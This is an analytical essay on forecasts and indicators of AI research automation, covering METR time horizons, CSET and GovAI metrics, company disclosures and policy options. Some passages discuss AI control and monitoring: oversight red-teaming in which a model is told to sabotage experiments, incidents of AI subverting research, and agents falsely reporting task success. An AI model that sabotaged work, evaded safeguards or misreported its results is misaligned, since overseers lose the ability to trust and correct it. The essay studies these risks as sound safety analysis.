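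Both sides also think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will match or beat expert humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They name SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions) and even the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. They disagree about what that would prove. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but think it is smaller, and they count some benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close automation is.

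Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the same split elsewhere. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about future benchmark scores than about how much one can infer from them. Two people can therefore agree about every score in 2027 and still disagree about whether human research jobs will end.

At the other extreme, none of the writers would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. An AI system can do well on average and still fail worse than any human would, for example by claiming to have booked a flight when it hadn't. The *AI 2027* writers think developers will fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while the other two think it will take much longer.

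The same part of the essay contains a more important prediction, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* writers agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, Larsen by 2033 and Lifland by 2035, so Kokotajlo's median was about a year past the cutoff.

On safety, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other ways of controlling AI. In their guide, they call control without alignment "not particularly hard" in substance and say it needs no scientific breakthrough. The *AI 2027* writers expect such controls to work on weaker systems but fail on increasingly superhuman ones.

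Both sides agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed even though they did not expect an intelligence explosion, because secrecy would hamper oversight at any pace of improvement. This is the point in the *Asterisk* essay closest to the workshop report's warning about strategic surprise. The essay attributes it to named people at both ends of the debate, while the report gives only an unattributed consensus.

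### Benchmarks and mathematics in 2026

The prediction about benchmarks looks good so far, and perhaps too cautious. Anthropic has the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified, 93%, but faulty tests that reject some correct solutions limit what that score means. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found such tests in at least 59% of them, or about 82. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than about 84%, so higher scores may be partly due to leaked answers. The essay's rule is to grade both human experts and AIs by the benchmark's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is close to saturated by that rule, though it stopped being an informative measure of programming skill somewhat earlier.

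Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose much faster than that. Humans can solve all of the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models. The joint essay required a single system without tuning for each task, and 62.7% doesn't meet its standard of saturation. But the writers had allowed until 2027 or 2028, and systems may reach saturation sooner.

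Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". It is harder to judge how recent maths results bear on that forecast. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

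If even a good share of these hold up, AI is producing new mathematical knowledge more than two years before the date in the prediction. Whether that makes the prediction wrong depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. A company chose to have the model work on mathematics and to publish the results. Answers in mathematics are also easy to check, as Abhi Mahajan pointed out, so success there is weak evidence about discoveries that need a laboratory. Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, gives recent results more weight. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that creative-looking mathematics helped persuade him that fully self-improving AI is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Clark's company would profit if he is right, but he has said what kind of evidence changed his mind.

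The prediction about flights to Paris can't be proven wrong before the end of 2029. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports the wider claim behind it, that AI's performance on real work lags well behind its benchmark scores. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would suggest.

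### How the forecasts moved

Reports on how the *AI 2027* writers' views have changed often mix up different people and milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for presenting Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. When they published *AI 2027*, the writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later.

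The *automated coder* milestone is AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The *superhuman AI researcher* milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. *Strong AGI* can do virtually all cognitive work, not just AI research.

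| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The two had lengthened their forecasts during 2025, and the joint essay reflects those forecasts near their longest. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their forecasts for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, mostly because AI had completed longer coding tasks than they expected. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to strong AGI, moved earlier by about as much.

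By August they had a second way to estimate the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, and assume that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the extra speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

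The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the automated coder arrives in late 2027. If uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, it arrives in spring 2030. Part of the evidence for fast doubling comes from Anthropic's employee surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, and METR's trial had already shown that people judge their own speed badly. Lifland and his colleagues adjust the estimates to allow for some of this. They were encouraged that uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates, but admitted that they might have unintentionally chosen numbers that fit what they already believed.

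The same update compares *AI 2027* with what had happened. Real progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The section on coding in early 2026 had held up well. The mid-2026 section, in which China combines its AI projects into a single national effort, had apparently not come true, and the scenario was least accurate about how much the public would care about AI. This pattern slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects and that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts showed this, which he conceded.

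In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027* in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

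They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that the companies have an interest in making such claims. The episode illustrates, on a small scale, the danger the joint essay warned about, because the information that moved these forecasts by a year or more had been held inside one company. The data behind Naam's more sceptical view comes from OpenAI and Google, partly because Anthropic has published less detail, so the two latest assessments don't describe the same firms.

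The new forecast also makes two of the joint predictions harder to defend. If METR is right, a doubling in the pace of AI progress is much more than most people would have understood by "not dramatically" faster. And although a superhuman AI researcher is not strong AGI, full superintelligence follows it by only four months in *AI 2027*. The group has since made very fast jumps less likely in its forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better methods. Even so, it is hard to expect automated researchers in 2027 and also believe that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Unlike the essay's forecasts, the newer ones assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

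### The metrics the two sides promised

At the end of the essay, its writers said they were working together on metrics that would help distinguish their two futures before either arrived, and told readers to "stay tuned". Narayanan and Kapoor separately planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular industries.

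The nearest published work appears to be *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026). Its 18 authors include Narayanan, Helen Toner and Steve Newman. Three of the 18, counting Kapoor, were involved in the workshop report and its drafting, and none wrote *AI 2027*. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains the approach. Researchers give an AI system a long, messy, realistic task, step in when necessary, and study the logs. One example is Carlini's experiment, in which Claude agents built a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

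This kind of test addresses a real dispute over the size of the gap between benchmark scores and useful work. It can also show when a low score only means that a CAPTCHA stopped the system. But the samples are small and people have to judge the results, so the two sides could interpret a mixed outcome differently. The AI Futures Project, meanwhile, grades how closely events have followed its own scenario. Neither exercise is the measure promised in the essay, which both sides would agree in advance could count against one of them.

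Such a measure would be hard to design, because different evidence would count against each position. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they have said that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. METR's estimate, which transformed the other side's forecasts, is about the speed of research inside one company and gives Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change their minds. They do accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The 2025 agreement therefore ruled out some evidence that people had hoped would settle the matter, such as benchmark records and embarrassing failures at everyday tasks, but it left the central question unresolved. It postponed the dispute more than it narrowed it. If *AI 2027* is right about the timing, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim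 will face its first serious test in 2027, when a company with a fully automated research staff either keeps accelerating or stalls for lack of data from the outside world.

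## The indicators the report asked for, and what has been published

While the opposed forecasters were promising metrics, CSET was finishing its own list of signs that AI research was becoming automated. Workshop participants had proposed and ranked these signs, and Toner and colleagues published 14 of them in January 2026 as a first, incomplete set. They accepted that new data might not settle which forecast was right, but thought it could still show much more clearly how far automation had gone. A lot of data has been published since, much of it in October and November 2026.

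### Fourteen signs of automation

Toner and colleagues marked six indicators as especially easy to collect straight away and six as especially valuable. Three have both marks.

| Group | Indicator | Easy to collect | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities | Doing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| | Doing "messy" tasks | | Yes |
| | Picking up new facts, skills and ideas on the fly | | Yes |
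| Benchmarks of AI research skills | Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| | Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| | Ideation | | |
| | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Signs inside AI companies | How companies divide their research spending | | |
| | Hiring and layoffs in research | | |
| | Size and sophistication of the tasks that staff hand to AI | | Yes |
| | Which tasks AI research involves | | |
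| | Gap between internal and released models | Yes | |
| | Measurements of AI research progress | Yes | Yes |
| | Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

A messy task has vague instructions, depends on a lot of context, involves other people or has no clear measure of success. Most work is messy to some degree, but most tests use clean tasks because those are easier to write and score.

The first two groups may be *leading* indicators, which move before companies change how they work, because a model has to be capable of a task before anyone relies on it. The signs inside companies are more often *trailing* indicators, which move afterwards. They describe real work, but they might come too late if automation happened quickly. For example, a company could sideline its researchers within months and change its hiring only later.

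The table leaves out detail about several of the signs from inside companies. A company that lays off junior research engineers and hires more research scientists probably expects AI to take over the engineering first. The share of computing power given to AI-designed experiments would show how much managers trust AI's judgement. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that would support the expanding-pie model.

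### The ladder of research skills

Toner and colleagues arranged the benchmarks as a ladder, from the work that looks easiest to automate to the hardest.

1. *Engineering*: writing and debugging code, making programs faster, running computing clusters, designing chips.
2. *Experiments*: setting them up, gathering data and analysing it.
3. *Ideation*: proposing experiments and recognising what the results mean. A benchmark could test whether an AI system finds ways to improve another model.
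4. *Strategy and leadership*: choosing a direction, setting priorities and coordinating the work. A benchmark could ask for an entire research campaign.

In January 2026 there were several benchmarks for the first rung and a few for the second. Toner and colleagues knew of none for the other two. The upper rungs are hard to test because a realistic test needs training code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and a model may have been trained on the public ones.

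AI research can be fully automated only once AI can do the work on the top rung, which is strategy. If AI learns strategy last, its scores there could stay near zero until shortly before full automation, even if the tests were perfect and AI had mastered the lower rungs quickly.

As a partial workaround, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next. If it took two years to get from the first to the second and one year to get from the second to the third, the last step might take less than a year. But four rungs provide only two intervals before the last one, and the rungs may not be evenly spaced. They also overlap, since designing a large software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment.

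### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

The first indicator on the list already had a well-known measure. METR gives AI models a set of software tasks that skilled people have also done, and compares each model's success with the time people needed. It then fits a curve through the results. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve has a simple form:

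odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here H is the time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, k is 1, and the model would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

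Toner and colleagues thought the measure unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because it had risen so steadily. But it needs tasks that the best models cannot do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR said that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, whereas Toner and colleagues thought highly automated research would require AI to complete tasks that take people several months.

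Critics also dispute what the lower figures mean. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the people whose times set the scale are a small and unrepresentative group. He also objects that the tasks can be scored by a computer, that they never involve other agents, and that mistakes in them rarely carry a penalty. METR had listed these differences from real work, so the dispute is over how much they matter.

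Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tests the assumption behind the curve with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He finds that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal gains in ability, which matters for anyone extrapolating the line. The later doublings also represented larger gains than some of the early ones, so the finding doesn't necessarily favour the sceptics.

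METR published an updated time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks extend the scale, but METR estimated how long people would need to complete them, so the top of the scale relies more on judgement than it did before.

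### Benchmarks for engineering and experiments

On the engineering rung, it is now difficult to find tests that are still hard enough, as the scores on SWE-bench Verified showed. The experiment rung has a more informative test, PostTrainBench, in which an AI system tries to improve an openly available model with further training. The standard version allows ten hours on a single chip. Clark gives the scores in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

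| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus, software from the start-up Intology | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

In less than a year, the best score rose from about a fifth to almost nine-tenths of the human baseline. Opus 5 gained 10.6 points from Locus, so a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. An outsider who tested only the bare model would underestimate what a company could do with it. Intology has an interest in a high score because it wants to automate research, but the benchmark's creators verified the result and checked for cheating.

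Intology also built a version of the test that allows more computing power. Locus scored 51.6% on it after using more than 4,000 hours of chip time. Clark, whose company Anthropic made the Claude models in the table, guesses that some system will beat the human baseline on the standard test before the end of 2026. Even so, the test is a well-defined task with a single number to improve.

### Tests of ideas and judgement

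No benchmark existed for the upper rungs when CSET published its list, but two tests have since come close to one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a *shadow evaluation*.

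The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both pieces of work. A repeat of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Shadow evaluation avoids two of the problems Toner and colleagues described. An unpublished paper can't have been in a model's training data, and its authors are better placed than anyone to judge an answer to their own question. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the alternative, submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review, is unreliable because reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts vary. But their own study used only two papers, and authors may undervalue a good approach that differs from theirs. Researchers from CSET and the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which workshop organiser Steve Newman leads, took part in the study, so it came partly from the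 circle that asked for such tests.

METR's November update reported similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a routine task for its staff, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results.

AI has done much better in mathematics. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a proof that a computer can check line by line. So coming up with ideas doesn't seem to be beyond AI. Picking out the good ones may be harder, as two of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought, especially when no computer can check them.

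### What companies say AI does for them

The best-known figure from inside companies is the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

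These figures are easy to collect, but they count lines of code rather than hours of work, so they are weak evidence of how much faster research has become. The companies also choose what counts as AI-written. The total would include code from a programmer who dictates every step to a model and from one who approves a finished program.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, comes closer to what CSET wanted to know about the tasks that staff hand over to AI. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they may overrate Claude's role. A consistent bias would distort the level more than the trend, but Anthropic changes its models often, so the bias could change too.

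Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible if the work Claude leads was never what limited the company's pace. Anthropic's staff later told METR that their research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions.

OpenAI published its first detailed account of how AI is accelerating its research, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), on 6 September. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*,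 Kahn (2026) reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is the most useful of the company documents because it reports failures as well as successes. Its success rates are OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents complete a task by themselves.

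| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also reported success rates by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. All three are engineering tasks, so success varies widely even on the bottom rung of the ladder. An agent that fails about two-thirds of day-long tasks on its own can be an "intern" for tasks of several days only if someone divides up the work and corrects it.

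Naam used the company data to check METR's chart. He found that AI could complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after he adjusted OpenAI's data for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times.

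Naam's 16-minute horizon also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at almost half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon would be around two hours. In this data, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, presumably because the type of task matters so much. The 50% figure may be the better guide for a company that can cheaply check results and try again, while Naam's figure is better for one that wants to leave agents alone.

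OpenAI's update also includes some of the spending data that CSET wanted. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, roughly double the threshold a month earlier. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and people can easily exaggerate what they would give up in a hypothetical trade. The survey question is still better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare the agents with something else they need.

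### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most important measurement of research progress came from METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR reviewed scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, which led to changes in several forecasts. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

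Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's visible acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend money on other things.

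Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

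Outsiders can check little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible from a company that says its progress is about to double. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for the causes of the speedup, but it seems weaker for measurements of its size, which would help a competitor much less.

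The assessment also provided data on the gap between internal and released models. METR learned of three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The gap changed the main result: in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speedup grew from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report, which included newer internal models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Peter Wildeford, who signed the CSET report, remarked that the acceleration is visible only in the internal models. This is a mild version of the report's secrecy scenario, in which research speeds up out of public view.

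A longer gap may mean that a company wants to keep an advantage, or that its model isn't safe to release. To interpret this indicator, outsiders would need to know the reason for a delay as well as its length.

METR's estimate also raised doubts about Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained doubling. Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and the report and thought the company had probably already crossed it. METR's interval extends well below a doubling, so the evidence doesn't settle the point. Anthropic has promised to report on its pace and where it stands against the policy.

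In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, *perplexity* figures covering the history of its pretraining, and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is hard to inflate by training a model for particular tests. But it improves with more chips as well as with better methods, whereas CSET suggested tracking the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. Perplexity figures would show whether research had become more productive only if companies also disclosed the computing power behind them.

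### Why researchers' impressions were a poor choice

CSET marked researchers' impressions as both easy to collect and especially valuable. They have proved easy to collect. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported half that figure.

METR called the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic on this point in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

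The figure of 12 could still be roughly right for individuals. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work that determines Anthropic's pace 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the company would move twice as fast overall. But the polls can't show whether this happened. Toner and colleagues also had a more modest use in mind, learning from researchers which parts of the work still need people. Interviews are good for that, and METR's conversations with Anthropic's staff produced this kind of information.

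### GovAI's metrics and the missing question of oversight

Two months after CSET's report, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed their own list. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI really does, and can't show whether human oversight is keeping up. Their 14 metrics come in four groups, which a blog post also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes:

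- *Experimental* metrics test models under controlled conditions, for example to see whether oversight systems work.
- *Survey* metrics ask staff for their views, such as how much more productive AI makes them.
- *Operational* metrics record research as it happens, including how researchers spend their time.
- *Organisational* metrics describe the company, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital and not to labour.

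GovAI's list overlaps heavily with CSET's but deals much more directly with oversight. The workshop's first concern was that people would lose sight of what automated research was doing, yet none of CSET's 14 indicators measures this by itself. The closest is the frequency of human review, which the report mentions as one way to assess delegated tasks.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to measure oversight. In *oversight red-teaming*, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research, for instance by spoiling an experiment, and checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, the company examines how serious past defects in its work were, how long they took to find and how much review they had received. They also suggest counting incidents in which AI systems subverted the research process.

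*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies two limits. Red-teaming of this kind mostly tests automated safeguards, not whether the people in charge understand the research, and the retrospectives are trailing indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The paper also raises the harder problem of deciding what value of any metric would mean the risk had become too high. Companies that publish such figures have not proposed levels at which they would limit automation.

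Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research. OpenAI's November update partly addresses this with data on staff time. Recorded time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. But these data don't show whether safety research produced results as quickly as the rest of the company did.

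### Which indicators have data

By the end of November 2026, 11 of CSET's 14 indicators had at least some published data, including all six that it had marked as easy. The other three seem to have no suitable data. There is no accepted measure of whether AI can learn on the fly, no published record of how AI companies' research hiring has shifted between roles, and no regular account of the new work researchers take up as AI takes over their old work. CSET considered learning on the fly one of the six most valuable indicators.

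Outsiders did most of the measuring for the first two groups of indicators. There are many benchmarks for engineering and a good one for experiments, but only two case studies and one set of METR tasks for the higher-level work of ideas and strategy. All the data on the signs inside companies comes from the companies, and an outsider has examined the records in depth only at Anthropic, which removed much of the evidence before publication. Each company also uses its own definitions, so Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% don't show which company has automated more. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators, which would first require a common definition.

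## Policy options, and two documents that went further

Toner and colleagues end their findings with options for policymakers to consider, not a call for a law like the one OpenAI wants. They explain that participants were too uncertain about how automation would proceed to settle on strong recommendations. This was probably unavoidable, since people who disagree about whether AI progress will explode or level off are unlikely to agree on an expensive measure that makes sense in only one of those cases. Toner and colleagues also concede that someone still has to work out which policies would be sufficient for the extreme risks of a rapid acceleration. A government that adopted every option on their list might still be unready for the scenario that led them to call for preparation.

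### What governments could do

Participants were most interested in transparency. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release, which is patchy. Toner and colleagues explain that collecting the data takes effort that companies have little incentive to make, that the data may reveal trade secrets, and that a company may prefer to publish figures that help it raise money. Disclosure could be voluntary or mandatory, and companies could report to the public or only to the government. They could also give the government detailed private reports and publish more general ones.

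The voluntary route already exists, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has technical partnerships with AI companies. To compel disclosure, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The government invoked the act in January 2024 to collect information privately on frontier AI development, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That September the government proposed a rule to require regular reports, but never finalised it.

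New whistleblower protections would fill a gap in existing law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who thought her company had handed its research to an AI system nobody understood might have no illegal conduct to report.

Rules for internal deployment matter because companies use their best models on their own research before anyone outside sees them. Several companies' safety frameworks already treat the ability to automate AI research as a reason for stronger safeguards. Toner and colleagues consider these frameworks immature and want best practices for internal use, with oversight of how companies apply them. They also warn that the EU's AI Act may not reach a model that a company uses only outside the EU.

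The resilience measures would be useful even if progress stayed gradual. They include better defences against cyberattacks, preparation for upheaval in the labour market, and "break-glass" plans that a government would draw up in advance for a sudden jump in capabilities. The 2026 report describes these plans in no more detail than the 2023 roundtable described its own plans for AI accidents.

The other options concern competition between companies and countries. If AI systems do the research, the number of chips a company has will largely determine how much research it can do, so export controls would let the United States and its allies slow rivals' automation. Intelligence agencies could also find out how far foreign companies have automated their research, especially companies that share nothing voluntarily. Both ideas follow from the report's reasoning, but they are in tension with its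 warning that competition will push companies to automate as fast as they can. Toner and colleagues don't discuss the possibility that a country afraid of falling behind because of chip controls may take more risks with the chips it has.

Their point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is more of a warning than a policy option. These models have stayed close behind the best closed ones, and some approaches to regulation assume they always will. Those approaches could fail if automated research widened the gap between a company's internal models and everything available outside.

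### Whether a legal duty would dry up informal sharing

Some attendees with government experience praised frontier companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues write that a legal duty to report could undermine this by giving company lawyers more say over what staff may tell officials, and by fixing the list of things to report while understanding of the subject keeps changing. They suggest softer methods where possible, such as informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships.

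The worry about outdated rules is well founded. If a law in January 2026 had required companies to report METR's time horizon, by May they would have had to report a number that METR considered unreliable for the best models.

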